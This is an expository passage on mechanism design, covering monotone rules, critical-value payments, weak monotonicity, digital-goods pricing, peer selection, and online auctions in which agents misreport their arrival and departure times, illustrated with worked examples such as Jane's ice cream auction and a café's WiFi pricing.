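When an agent can only win or lose, and losers pay nothing, the others' reports set a price for winning. The agent should win if its value is above that price and lose if it is below. A truthful mechanism must therefore use a monotone rule, under which a winner who reports a higher value still wins. The price must be the agent's critical value, the lowest value it could report and still win.

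Conversely, any monotone rule becomes truthful if winners pay their critical values. An agent whose value is above this price wants to win, and an honest report makes it win. An agent whose value is below the price would have to overpay to win.

Some rules fail this test whatever the payments. Suppose an auctioneer gives the painting to the second-highest bidder, and Alice's rivals bid 90 and 50. She wins with a bid of 60 but loses with a bid of 95. She will bid honestly at a value of 60 only if winning costs her at most 60 more than losing, and at a value of 95 only if it costs at least 95 more, so no payments can keep her honest at both values.

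The economist Roger Myerson's analysis of auctions, published in 1981, includes mechanisms that involve chance. Let x(v) be an agent's probability of winning when it reports v, with the others' reports fixed, and let p(v) be its expected payment. For an agent of value v not to report w, and for an agent of value w not to report v, we need

v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(w) − p(w) and w·x(w) − p(w) ≥ w·x(v) − p(v).

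Adding these and cancelling the payments gives (v − w)(x(v) − x(w)) ≥ 0, so a higher report can never reduce the chance of winning. If an agent that reports zero pays nothing, the payments must also satisfy

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

This formula charges for each increase in the probability of winning at the value where that increase occurs. For example, suppose a seller with a single buyer offers a half chance of getting a painting for 20, or the painting for certain for 50. The buyer prefers the half chance if she values the painting at between 40 and 60, and the certain purchase if she values it at more than 60. Her probability of winning rises from 0 to 1/2 at a value of 40, so the formula charges half of 40, or 20, for that increase. The probability rises from 1/2 to 1 at a value of 60, so the formula charges another half of 60, or 30, for a total of 50.

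With only one buyer, no other reports can change the menu, so *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) treats a mechanism and its menu as the same thing. It also includes in every menu the option of getting nothing and paying nothing, so the buyer never loses by taking part.

### Payments for an auctioneer's shortcut

Critical values also solve the problem in the auction that accepted the largest licence bids first. In that auction, one firm valued the eastern licence at 80 and another valued the western licence at 80. The eastern firm gained by bidding 110 to beat a bid of 100 for the pair.

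The shortcut is a monotone rule, because raising a bid can only move it up the list. The eastern firm wins only if it outbids the firm that wants the pair, so its critical value is 100. If it bid 110, it would win and pay 100, which is 20 more than the licence is worth to it, so it no longer has a reason to lie. The firm could also lie about which licences it wants, so Parkes's condition for these auctions adds that a winning bid must still win if the bidder asks for only some of the same items.

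The new payments don't improve the allocation, since the firm that wants the pair still wins. But the designer can improve it by changing the order in which the auctioneer considers bids. Parkes describes a method by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham that ranks bids by their amount divided by the square root of the number of items they cover. With m items for sale, the method achieves at least 1/√m of the highest possible total value. In the example, the bid for the pair now counts as about 71, so the two bids of 80 come first and the total value rises from 100 to 160.

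In this case, however, neither winner pays anything. Either firm's bid is enough to block the bid for the pair, so the other firm could win with a bid of zero. Pivot payments with an exact calculation would have charged each firm 20.

### More than two outcomes: weak monotonicity

An agent may care about many outcomes, such as which of several licences it gets. Suppose that, with the others' reports fixed, the mechanism chooses a when the agent reports θ and b when it reports θ′. The rule is weakly monotone if, in every such case,

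vᵢ(θ′, b) − vᵢ(θ′, a) ≥ vᵢ(θ, b) − vᵢ(θ, a).

If changing a report moves the decision from a to b, the reported value of b minus that of a must be at least as high in the new report as in the old one. When the only outcomes are winning and losing, this is the same monotone rule as before.

If a truthful mechanism doesn't use chance, it never switches a firm from one licence to another when the firm's preference for the first grows stronger and the other firms' reports stay the same. Suppose a mechanism gives a firm the eastern licence when the firm values it at 50 and the western at 30, but gives it the western when it values them at 60 and 35. In the first case, the eastern licence can cost at most 20 more than the western, or the firm would gain by reporting 60 and 35. In the second, it must cost at least 25 more, or the firm would gain by reporting 50 and 30. Both can't hold, so the mechanism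 isn't truthful.

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation*, proved that the condition is also sufficient in a variety of settings, meaning that any weakly monotone rule that doesn't involve chance can be made truthful with suitable payments. A designer can therefore test a decision rule before working out the payments. In a supplement, the same researchers showed that the result depends on the rule having finitely many possible outcomes.

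The condition isn't sufficient everywhere, because it compares reports only two at a time. Suppose an agent has one of just three types:

| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 0 | a |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 3 | b |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 2 | c |

Each pair of types satisfies weak monotonicity. For example, b is worth 1 more than a to the first type and 2 more to the second. But b must cost at least 1 more than a, or the first type would misreport to get b. For the same reason, c must cost at least 1 more than b, and a at least 1 more than c. No prices can satisfy all three requirements.

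Parkes lists a 2005 result by Saks and Yu that rules out such cases when the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any average of two possible valuations is also possible. If the example met this condition, the mechanism would also have to choose outcomes for mixtures of the three types, and no way of choosing them would be weakly monotone.

### Pricing a digital good

Copying a digital good such as a film download costs almost nothing, so the seller can always give every bidder what they choose from their menu, however many choose to buy. The only difficulty is setting prices without knowing what bidders are willing to pay.

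Suppose three bidders value the download at 10, 10 and 4. A seller who knew these values and had to choose a single price would charge 10 and earn 20, since a price of 4 would bring in only 12. But if the seller computes the price from the bids, one of the first two bidders can bid 4. With bids of 10, 4 and 4, a price of 10 brings in 10 and a price of 4 brings in 12, so the seller charges 4 and that bidder saves 6.

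Following the menu principle, the seller can compute each bidder's price from the other bids only. Each bidder who values the download at 10 then faces a price based on bids of 10 and 4. The best price for those two bids is 10, which would bring in 10, while a price of 4 would bring in 8. The third bidder faces a price based on bids of 10 and 10, which is also 10, and doesn't buy. The seller still earns 20 if bidders buy when the price equals their value. A bidder who values the download at 10 can no longer lower their own price by bidding 4, and would only lose the chance to buy at 10.

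In other cases this repair earns the seller very little. Suppose ten bidders value the download at 10 and ninety value it at 1. The seller could earn 100 by charging everyone 10 or by charging everyone 1. For each high bidder, the other bids are nine 10s and ninety 1s, so the best price is 1, which would bring in 99 instead of 90. For each low bidder, the other bids are ten 10s and eighty-nine 1s, so the best price is 10. The high bidders pay 1 each, the low bidders buy nothing, and the seller earns 10.

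When the calculation of the best price is close, leaving out a bidder's own bid tips it toward the wrong price. Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, who began publishing on digital goods in 2001, used random sampling to avoid this. The seller randomly splits the bidders into two groups, finds the best single price for each group, and offers it to the other group. Bidders can't affect their own price, so honest bidding remains a dominant strategy.

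Suppose the split puts six high and forty-four low bidders in the first group and the rest in the second. The best price is 10 for the first group and 1 for the second. The seller offers each group the other's best price, so all fifty bidders in the first group buy at 1, and the four high bidders in the second buy at 10. The seller earns 90 instead of 10.

Random sampling is less reliable with few bidders. With bids of 10, 10 and 4, the seller earns 20 if the two high bidders land in different groups, which happens half the time. If the high bidders land in one group and the third bidder in the other, the high bidders pay only 4 each. If all three land in one group, the other group has no bids to set a price from.

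Neither method can raise much revenue from a bidder who values the good far more than anyone else. If the bids are 100, 10 and 10, a seller going by the other bids would charge the first bidder 10. Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues therefore compared their auctions' revenue with that of the best single price that sells at least two copies.

The same idea has been harder to use where goods are scarce. *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (Córdoba and Hammond, 1998) divides traders into two groups and uses each group's reports to determine what the other can afford. The two groups' trades need not balance, so one additional trader absorbs the difference where possible. The mechanism isn't always truthful, but for most economies the chance that anyone can gain by lying falls to zero as the number of traders grows.

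### When a report can't affect its author's own outcome

Own-report independence lets an agent's report decide what the agent gets, as long as it doesn't change the prices. Some mechanisms also prevent a report from affecting the agent's own outcome at all. Suppose the members of a society must award a prize to one of themselves. If everyone votes, a member in a close race has a reason not to vote for her strongest rival. The society can remove this reason by letting only half the members vote and awarding the prize to someone in the other half, so that no voter can win.

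If a voter cares only about whether she wins the prize, her menu contains a single item, so all reports are equally good for her and honesty is dominant. She has less reason to be honest than a bidder in a second-price auction, where every dishonest bid does worse than honesty against some rival bids. A small bribe, or the effort of finding out who deserves the prize, would change her vote.

The rule can also miss the best candidate, who may be among the voters. In *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) describe work by Holzman and Moulin and by Alon and colleagues showing that no deterministic truthful rule can always choose a deserving winner. Alon and colleagues designed randomized rules that come close.

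Bloch and colleagues study the case where people who don't win still care who does. A planner has one cash grant to give to a member of a group. The members know who is needy, but the planner doesn't. Each member most wants the grant herself. Failing that, she prefers that it go to a friend rather than an enemy, whether or not they are needy. Two members can also be impartial toward each other. The planner wants honesty to be a dominant strategy and wants the grant to go to a needy member if the group has any.

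A member's preferences don't depend on who is needy, so reporting need honestly can be a dominant strategy only if she is indifferent between her possible reports. Her report must not change her own chance of getting the grant, or shift the grant towards her friends or away from her enemies.

This is possible if the planner knows who is impartial to whom, and if for every two members there is a third who is impartial to both. The planner ignores what members report about themselves, their friends and their enemies. A member is eligible only if everyone impartial to her reports that she is needy. The needy members then have equal chances. Bloch and colleagues also give rules that rely on reports from enemies or from friends, under stricter conditions on who knows whom.

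If the planner doesn't know the relationships and there are at least four members, no rule can achieve both aims. The proof compares two situations with four members, Erin, Frank, Grace and Hugo. In the first, only Erin is needy, and she and Frank are enemies. In the second, only Hugo is needy, and he and Grace are enemies. All other pairs are impartial.

When everyone reports the first situation, Erin must get the grant. If she alone switches to reporting the second, she must still get it, because otherwise she would have a reason to lie when the second situation is true. If Frank then switches too, so that only he and Erin report the second situation, she must still get the grant, because otherwise he could hurt her, his enemy, by lying when the first situation is true.

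If everyone instead starts by reporting the second situation, Hugo gets the grant. By the same argument, he must still get it after he and Grace switch to reporting the first. But the four reports are then the same as before, and the grant can't go to both Erin and Hugo.

Even a planner who knows all the relationships may be unable to meet both aims. Bloch and colleagues consider groups of at least four in which a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy are always friends, and a friend's enemy is always an enemy. They show that a rule meeting both aims exists if and only if everyone is friends or the group contains at least three camps that are impartial to one another. A camp can contain two hostile factions, so a village made up only of two hostile factions is a single camp and has no such rule.

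The planner can still do better than drawing lots. One option is to pick a member at random and let her give the grant to someone else, choosing among her friends first. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of being needy and everyone has three friends. A needy member then gets the grant about 66% of the time, compared with 30% for drawing lots. Another option is to pick two members at random and let the others vote between them, which gives the grant to a needy member at most 51% of the time. But if everyone has exactly one friend, letting a random member choose is no better than drawing lots.

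### How far the guarantee can extend

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, without payments or chance, the only truthful rules are dictatorships if at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order. The dictator's menu contains every outcome that can win, and everyone else's contains only the dictator's choice.

Ordinary voting shows how a rule can fail to be truthful. Suppose five people each vote for x, y or z, and z wins ties. Two have voted for y and two for z. The fifth prefers x to y and y to z. Her menu contains only y and z, since she cannot elect x. She would choose y from this menu, but an honest vote for x elects z.

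Designers can avoid the theorem's restrictions if there are only two outcomes, where majority voting is truthful, or if people's preferences follow a known pattern. Suppose three colleagues want the office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each is happier the closer the office is to their preferred temperature. If the mechanism chooses the middle report, the third colleague's menu runs from 18 to 20. An honest report gives her 20, the closest she can get to 23.

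Payments allow more. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents might place any values on them, every truthful rule without chance is an affine maximiser. Such a rule gives each agent i a fixed weight cᵢ and each outcome a a fixed bonus c(a), then chooses the outcome with the highest value of

c(a) + Σᵢ cᵢ·vᵢ(rᵢ, a).

When the weights are equal and positive and there are no bonuses, the mechanism chooses the efficient decision. The payments are a weighted version of the pivot payments. Each agent pays the weighted loss it causes the others, including any change in the bonus, divided by its own weight.

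For example, suppose the three neighbours with values of +40, −25 and −10 for a wall agree to count the third neighbour's value twice. The total is now −5, so they don't build it. The third neighbour's report costs the others 15, and she pays half of that, 7.50, to avoid a loss of 10. The second neighbour pays 20 to avoid a loss of 25, and the first pays nothing.

Roberts's theorem assumes that an agent may care about every detail of the outcome, so it doesn't apply to most auctions, where bidders care only about what they receive themselves. For example, the shortcut of accepting the largest bids first is truthful with critical-value payments, but no set of fixed weights and bonuses reproduces its choices.

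## What new ways to lie appear when agents choose when to report?

Bidders in a second-price auction have no reason to lie when they all bid at the same time, but Parkes shows with a small example that they may have reason to lie when such auctions are run in sequence.

### Waiting for a cheaper ice cream

Jane can make one ice cream cone an hour, and a cone melts if nobody buys it. Kate, Leo and Mia each want one cone. Their types, written as (arrival, departure, value), are (1, 2, 100), (1, 2, 80) and (2, 2, 60). Kate and Leo are happy to eat in either hour, while Mia arrives only for the second. Each hour, Jane holds a second-price auction among the buyers who have reported and not yet had a cone. A bid that loses in the first hour counts again in the second.

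If everyone is honest, Kate wins the first cone, pays Leo's bid of 80, and gains 20. Leo then wins the second cone and pays Mia's bid of 60.

Kate can do better by turning up an hour late. Leo is then alone in the first hour and gets his cone for free. In the second hour, Kate competes only with Mia, so she pays 60 and gains 40. Kate could also report on time but bid 61. Leo would win the first cone for 61, and Kate would win the second for 60.

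Each of Jane's auctions is truthful on its own, so if every buyer could be there for only one hour, each would do best to bid her value as soon as she arrived. But Kate can choose which auction to win, and therefore which rivals set her price. A cone in either hour is the same outcome to her, yet one report gets it for 80 and another for 60, which violates own-report independence. eBay bidders who wait until the last moments to bid are also choosing when to report.

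Neither lie is safe, because Kate doesn't know who will arrive in the second hour:

| Mia's value | Kate's gain if honest | If she waits, then bids 100 | If she bids 61 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia never comes | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 95 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Kate has to guess, much as Alice did in the first-price auction, and a wrong guess can waste value as well as money. If Mia values a cone at 95, honest bidding gives the cones to Kate and Mia, for a total value of 195. If Kate waits, the cones go to Leo and Kate, and the total is 180.

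### Which lies about time are possible?

Besides reporting late, an agent might claim to leave earlier than it really will. Suppose people at a book swap each bring one book and, on leaving, choose any book that nobody has taken. Someone who could stay until five may do better to leave at three if a person leaving at four wants the same book. *Online Housing Market* (Lesca, 2025) studies exchanges of this kind, without payments, and treats protection against late arrival and against early departure as separate properties. It proves that no procedure can provide both protections while also making people honest about their preferences, leaving nobody worse off than with what they brought, and always producing an efficient allocation.

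An agent might also overstate how long it can stay. Suppose Jane charges buyers who can stay for both hours the lower of the two hourly prices, as Parkes's repaired version of her auction in effect does. If Kate has to leave after the first hour, her price should be 80. If she claimed that she could stay for both, she would pay 60 and still receive her cone in the first hour.

By definition, an agent cannot report before arriving. *Optimal Dynamic Auctions* (Pai and Vohra, 2008) gives the example of airline passengers, who don't look for a ticket until they know they need to travel.

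Designers can rule out overstated stays only where they can check them. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005) observe in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* that agents can hide their presence but can't fake it. A café, for example, can require a customer to remain for as long as she said she would. Sometimes a seller can check a claim against known facts. Parkes's example is a theatre seller who knows that the show starts at seven and the journey takes two hours, and so doesn't believe anyone who claims a ticket bought after five would still be useful. A seller can also make the lie pointless by delaying delivery. The owner of a shared computer, for instance, can run a job early but release the result only at the customer's stated departure.

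Parkes calls such restrictions limited misreports. An agent of type (a, d, w) can report any value, but it can't report an arrival earlier than a or a departure later than d. It can therefore still shrink its window but can't stretch it. Truthful reporting has to be optimal only among these allowed reports.

This gives the designer more freedom over prices. In another of Parkes's examples, a buyer who reports being present in both periods can have the item for 20, while one who reports a single period must pay 30. A buyer who is present in both periods and values the item at 25 gets it in the second period, but a buyer who arrives in the second period and values it at 28 does not. The price of the same item in the same period depends on the buyer's report, but nobody can exploit this because a buyer who arrives late can't report an earlier arrival. The mechanism only has to charge an agent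 the lowest price for its outcome among the reports that the agent could have made.

If designers can't rule out overstated stays, they can lose most of the possible value. Suppose ten buyers with almost equal values arrive in the first hour, and all can wait ten hours. Jane could serve every one of them. But if she serves a patient buyer in the first hour, she must charge the same price as she would charge someone who has to leave then, or that person would claim to be patient too. Patience therefore earns no discount, and waiting is risky because each later hour might bring a buyer who values a cone far more than anyone before. Jane must serve such buyers to guarantee some fixed share of the best possible value. A patient buyer would therefore claim to be leaving at once unless Jane served her in the first hour. Jane has only one cone to sell in that hour, so the other nine buyers get nothing.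 Parkes uses this argument to prove that, when departures can't be verified, no truthful auction can guarantee any fixed share if it makes no random choices and honest buyers never lose money.

Some designers assume that agents can't lie about when they arrive. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, train a neural network to accept or reject tasks that need shared resources. Owners can lie about a task's value, its length and the resources it needs, but the provider sees when it arrives. Since the provider decides at once and can't reverse the decision, later reports can't change the task's price. Dehghan and colleagues have in mind an electric car already at a charging site, or a computing job that must start when its owner submits it. The assumption fits these cases well, but less well if the driver could plug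 in an hour later or the owner could save the job for the evening.

### Pricing WiFi in a café

The café study by Friedman and Parkes treated the difference between announced and true arrival times as a separate problem. Lavi and Nisan had already designed auctions for agents who arrive over time, but they were selling a fixed stock and could avoid the problem by using prices that never fell, so that nobody gained by waiting. A café's connections become available again when customers leave, so if its price could never fall, it would eventually turn away customers while connections stood idle.

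In the simplest version of the café, the owner can connect and disconnect customers freely, and each customer values every minute equally. With m connections, the café can hold a new auction every minute, in which the m highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing bid. This series of auctions is truthful, unlike Jane's. Kate drops out once she has a cone, so the timing of her win affects whom she and the others compete with. A customer who wants every minute keeps bidding, so winning one minute doesn't affect the price of the next. If she waits, she only gives up minutes she could have had for less than they are worth to her.

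This no longer works if each extra minute is worth less to a customer than the one before, or if the café can't cut off a customer once she is connected. For the general case, Friedman and Parkes use pivot payments calculated over the whole period. These payments make each customer want the highest possible total value, so she will report honestly and at once unless a late or false report would lead the café to decisions with a higher total value. Friedman and Parkes call a decision rule time-monotonic if no such report exists, and show that the payments make honesty dominant if and only if the rule has this property.

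Suppose the café has one connection and two customers who each want it for an hour. One is there from two until four and values the hour at 10. The other is there from two until three and values it at 8. If the café always connects the higher bidder first, it serves only the first customer. She pays 8, the value the other customer loses, and gains 2. If she waits until three to report, the café serves both, so she pays nothing and gains 10. Like the firm that overbid for the eastern licence, she profits from a lie that leads to a better allocation.

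If a rule's decisions were always optimal in hindsight, there would be no such mistake to correct. Such a rule rarely exists, because the café must decide before it knows who will come in next.

Calculating the bill is also difficult. A customer connected at three may delay someone who arrives at half past three, who in turn delays someone at four, and by then the first customer may have gone home. To calculate her bill, the café has to keep simulating a "virtual world" in which she never came, until her absence no longer makes a difference. Parkes and Singh use the name delayed VCG mechanism for the version in which everyone pays at the end, and credit it to Friedman and Parkes.

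Parkes and Singh also show that when the café can't foresee the future, the delayed mechanism works only if the café and its customers know the true probabilities of different arrivals and values, and the café chooses the plan with the highest expected total value. The café must also be able to put off a decision about a customer who has already reported. Otherwise, when a delay would improve the plan, a patient customer can cause it by reporting late.

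Under these conditions, honest and immediate reporting is Bayes-Nash incentive compatible, but not dominant. The café's forecasts assume that people report honestly, so if others lie, its plan may be poor and a customer may gain by lying too. Customers can expect to gain from taking part as long as an extra arrival never lowers the expected total value. That holds in a café, which can ignore a low bidder, but might not hold for a team of robots if a new robot blocks the others' path.

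Finding the best plan is hard even in a simple model, so Friedman and Parkes also tried a single fixed price, with customers served in order of arrival. The price never changes, so nobody has a reason to wait. In their calculations for a café with one connection, the best fixed price lost at most about 3% of the achievable value when the café was usually empty, and about 10% when it was busy. These figures assume random arrivals and values spread evenly over a known range. A price that fell when the café emptied might do better, but it would again give customers a reason to wait. *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design*, a later paper, applies a method that approximates the best plan to the coffeehouse. If everyone else is honest, a customer can expect to gain at most a small, adjustable amount by lying.

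### When a single report is not enough

Friedman and Parkes stated a version of the revelation principle for agents who arrive over time. It holds in their model, where departure times are not private information. Parkes shows that the principle can fail when agents can also lie about when they leave, using a two-period example he credits to Pai and Vohra.

A seller has one item and one possible buyer, who values it at $1. The buyer will either leave after the first day or stay for two days, and only she knows which. The seller offers her the item on the first day for $3, with a refund of $2.01 if she sends a message on the second. A buyer who is staying accepts, collects the refund and pays a net $0.99, for a gain of $0.01. A buyer who is leaving can't collect the refund, so she declines.

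Now suppose the seller replaces the offer with a direct mechanism that asks the buyer, on arrival, how long she will stay. To reproduce the same outcomes, it must give her the item on the first day for 99 cents if she answers two days, and nothing if she answers one. A buyer who is about to leave will answer two days and gain a cent, so the direct mechanism isn't truthful, even though the original offer worked.

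The usual proof of the revelation principle requires that a liar can get only what she could have gotten in the original mechanism. Here, a buyer who had already left could not have claimed the refund herself on the second day, but the direct mechanism would claim it for her.

Parkes restores the principle by adding "heartbeat" messages. The agent still reports its type once, but must also send an empty message in every period from its reported arrival to its reported departure. A buyer who leaves after the first day can't send the second day's heartbeat, so the seller can withhold her refund. The principle also holds without heartbeats if the designer can rule out overstated stays in some other way.

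Pai and Vohra's remedy is to hand over the item only at the departure time the buyer reported. A buyer who overstates her stay then gets it too late to use it. An honest buyer loses nothing if she doesn't mind when during her stay she gets the item, and the seller collects the same payments. This could work for an airline ticket or the result of a computation. But Jane can't keep a cone from the first hour until the second, so she would instead have to check which customers were still there.

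## Which rules make immediate and honest reporting a dominant strategy?

Suppose Jane can check which customers are still at her stand. A buyer can then report a shorter stay than her real one, but not a longer one. If each buyer wants one cone and values it equally at any time during her stay, a single test determines which decision rules Jane can make truthful.

As with a single item sold at one time, the test is monotonicity, but here it covers timing as well as value. Under a monotone rule, a winner still wins after reporting a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure, if the other reports stay the same. Hajiaghayi and colleagues introduced this test for goods such as processor time, and Parkes gives the general version. Any monotone rule that doesn't involve chance becomes truthful if winners pay their critical values on departure and losers pay nothing.

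### A shorter stay never costs less

An agent has a critical value c(a, d) for each pair of arrival time a and departure time d it might report. This is the lowest value with which it could win, given the others' reports. If no value would win, c(a, d) is infinite.

The proof starts with the lemma that, under a monotone rule, a tighter window never has a lower critical value. Suppose the critical value were 60 for a stay from one to four but 50 for a stay from two to three. An agent that reported a value of 55 would win with the shorter stay and lose with the longer one. A monotone rule doesn't allow this, because a winner must still win after reporting an earlier arrival and a later departure. The same contradiction arises whenever the tighter window has the lower critical value, because an agent could report a value between the two critical values.

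For any fixed reports from the others, an honest agent of type (a, d, w) wins and gains w − c(a, d) if w is above c(a, d), and otherwise gains nothing. If it lies, it can report any value, but the window it reports, (a′, d′), must fall inside its true one.

- If the lie makes the agent lose, it gains nothing. Honesty is at least as good, because an honest agent never pays more than its value.
- If the lie makes the agent win, it pays c(a′, d′). This price doesn't depend on the value it reports, and by the lemma it is at least c(a, d). The agent therefore gains at most w − c(a, d). Honesty earns exactly that when w is above c(a, d), and when w is below c(a, d), the lie loses money.

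Waiting to report is one of these lies, so the agent does best to report its true type as soon as it arrives.

The mechanism collects an agent's payment at departure because the critical value, the lowest value with which that agent could have won, may not be settled earlier. Someone who arrives after the agent has won can still change it.

### The ice cream auction, repaired

Parkes keeps Jane's rule for choosing winners and changes only what they pay. Each hour, the cone still goes to the highest bidder who hasn't had one. This rule is monotone because a buyer has no effect on anyone else until she wins. If Kate loses in every hour of her stay, a higher bid won each time, and the same bids would have won if she had come later, left earlier or bid less.

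Kate and Leo can both stay for two hours. Kate values a cone at 100 and Leo values one at 80. Mia comes for the second hour only and values one at 60. Kate still wins the first cone and Leo the second. Kate now pays 60 instead of 80, because if she had bid just over 60, she would have lost the first cone to Leo but beaten Mia to the second. Leo also pays 60, because he only has to outbid Mia once Kate has taken the first cone. Jane collects 120, compared with 140 if everyone had bid honestly in her original auction.

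Kate's price depends on the stay she reports and on Mia's value:

| Mia's value | Kate reports the first hour only | Second hour only | Both hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia never comes | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 95 | 80 | 95 | 80 |

In the original auction, Kate had to guess whether the price would fall in the second hour. Now an honest report always gets her the lower of the two hourly prices. Jane can calculate this price by rerunning the auction without Kate and finding the lowest winning bid during Kate's stay. The repaired auction therefore requires no forecast of who will come, and it always achieves at least half of the highest possible total value.

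Hajiaghayi and colleagues adapt the auction to a shared computer where jobs can arrive at any moment and each needs one unbroken hour. Whenever a job arrives or finishes, the highest bidder gets the machine, even if this interrupts another job. To limit interruptions, the mechanism multiplies a running job's bid by a factor that grows from 1 to 2 over the hour. Halfway through, a bid of 10 counts as about 14, so a newcomer has to bid more than that to take over.

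This rule is also monotone. If a job never finishes, jobs with higher bids must have interrupted it each time it ran. If its owner had submitted it later, any jobs that ran in its place would have had bids no higher than its own, and the same new jobs would have interrupted them too. The late job would face the same competition as before.

### Rules that no price can repair

Some sensible rules aren't monotone. Suppose Jane serves whoever has to leave soonest, and chooses the higher bidder if two buyers leave at the same time. Leo is there for the first hour and bids 20, Mia is there for the second and bids 60, and Kate is there for both and values a cone at 50. If Kate is honest, Leo gets the first cone, Mia gets the second, and Kate gets nothing. If Kate says she has to leave after the first hour, she outbids Leo and gets the first cone. Even if she pays her critical value of 20, she gains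 30 from the lie.

Jane can't solve this by changing the winners' prices. Parkes proves that a truthful rule that doesn't use randomness must be monotone under three conditions: honest agents never lose money by taking part, losers receive no payments, and agents can report any value and any time window within their true one.

Under these conditions, winners must pay their critical values, as in a sale held at one time. A lower price would give some losers a reason to exaggerate, and a higher one would leave some honest winners with a loss.

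Suppose that one agent wins at a profit, while another with a longer stay and at least as high a value would lose with the same reports from others. The losing agent gains nothing, since losers receive no payments. If it made the winner's report instead, it would get the item while it is present and pay less than the item is worth to it. The rule therefore can't be truthful.

The condition about losers matters because a seller can otherwise pay people not to lie. In Parkes's example, a buyer values an item at 10 and will stay for either one period or two. The seller serves her only if she is leaving after one. This rule is not monotone, but the seller can still make honesty optimal by charging a one-period buyer 8 and paying a two-period buyer 100 for going without. The two-period buyer then has no reason to hide her patience, and the one-period buyer can't pretend to be patient. Even a payment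 of 2 would be enough, since the two-period buyer could gain only 10 − 8 = 2 by lying.

If a rule sometimes fails the test, the designer can also correct it as it runs. *Expressiveness and Optimization under Incentive Compatibility Constraints in Dynamic Auctions* (Constantin, 2009) does this for buyers who each want a fixed number of items by a deadline. The mechanism plans ahead using samples of possible future bids, then discards any decision that a buyer could have profitably manipulated. Discarding decisions can waste items, so this approach needs a planning method that rarely lets buyers gain by lying.

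Critical values are still the standard tool for newer decision rules. Dehghan and colleagues charge each task accepted by their neural network the lowest reported value at which the network would have accepted it. Their guarantee also requires the network's decisions to be monotone.

### When agents can claim to stay longer

If Jane can't check who is still there, honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy in her repaired auction, because Kate can overstate her stay to get the first cone for 60 instead of 80. The prices are right for the stays people report, but Jane hands over the cone too soon.

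Parkes defines an agent's critical departure as the earliest departure it could have reported without raising its critical value. When Mia values a cone at 60, Kate's critical value is 80 for a one-hour stay and 60 for a two-hour stay, so her critical departure is the second hour. A rule is monotonic-late if it is monotone and never allocates an item before the winner's critical departure.

This prevents overstated stays. Suppose an agent will leave at three but claims it will stay until five. If the critical departure for the claimed stay is after three, the item arrives too late to be useful. If the critical departure is three or earlier, a stay until three has the same critical value as a stay until five, so an honest report would have got the same price.

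The condition is also necessary. Suppose a mechanism delivers an item at time two when the critical departure time is four. An agent that must leave at time two would face a higher price if it reported this honestly. By claiming it could stay until time four, it would still get the item in time and pay less.

Jane's cones melt, so she can't hold them back to meet this condition. A seller whose goods don't spoil doesn't always have to wait until the agent's reported departure. The seller can hand over the item as soon as the agent's critical value is certain not to fall any further.

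Hajiaghayi and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which agents can claim to have arrived earlier than they did but can't overstate how late they will leave. The mechanism must then hand over the item early enough that a false claim doesn't help. This deadline, which may be called the agent's critical arrival, is the latest arrival the agent could have reported without raising its critical value.

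| Lies the designer can rule out | Decision rule | When a winner must get the item |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrivals and late departures | Monotone | At any time in its reported stay |
| Early arrivals only | Monotone | No earlier than its critical departure |
| Late departures only | Monotone | No later than its critical arrival |

The repaired ice cream auction works in the last case as well as the first. Suppose Mia could claim to have arrived in the first hour. If her bid won the first cone, the cone would melt before she came. If her bid lost, the first hour's price must have been above it, so adding that hour to her stay would not lower what she paid.

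Preventing false departures can be harder when a bidder's value depends on other people's information, as in the earlier auction of drilling rights. Constantin found that truthful auctions over time can be reasonable in such settings if and only if no bidder can manipulate its departure.

### How far a report can change the price

The repaired auction violates own-report independence because the price of a cone in the first hour depends on how long Kate says she can stay. It is still truthful because the limits on misreports prevent some buyers from claiming the lower price.

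Hajiaghayi and colleagues state exactly how much freedom this gives the designer. Let L(θ) be the set of reports that an agent of type θ can make, including the honest one. With the others' reports fixed, the price of outcome k for that agent must satisfy

p(k, θ) = min { p(k, θ′) : θ′ is in L(θ) and reporting θ′ leads to k }.

As before, an agent must get each outcome at the lowest price available through any report it could make. An outcome that none of these reports leads to isn't on its menu. An honest report must also give the agent its favourite outcome at these prices. These two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for truthfulness.

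The result assumes that if one type can report being another, it can also make any report available to that other type. This holds when agents can only shrink their windows, because any window inside the shortened one is also inside the original. If agents can make any report, L(θ) is the same for every type, so all types face the same prices, which restores own-report independence.

Parkes's earlier example, in which a buyer present for both periods pays 20 and a buyer present for only one pays 30, satisfies these conditions. But it violates weak monotonicity, which truthful rules must satisfy when agents can make any report. If a buyer changes her report from a two-period stay with a value of 25 to a stay in only the second period with a value of 28, she reports a higher value for getting the item in the second period but no longer gets it. The usual proof that rules this out assumes each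 type can copy the other, but a buyer who arrives in the second period can't copy one who was there from the start.

An agent's price can depend on the arrival and departure times it reports, but not on the value it reports.

### Setting a price for every hour

A designer can start with prices instead of designing a decision rule and then calculating critical values. For each agent, the mechanism sets a price for every hour without using that agent's report. The agent gets the item if its value is at least the lowest price during its reported stay, and pays that price.

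A longer stay covers more hours, so it can't raise the lowest price, and the resulting rule is monotone. If the mechanism also waits until the first hour with the lowest price to hand over the item, the rule is monotonic-late, and the mechanism is truthful even if agents can overstate their stays. The designer still has to set prices so that the number of items promised never exceeds the supply.

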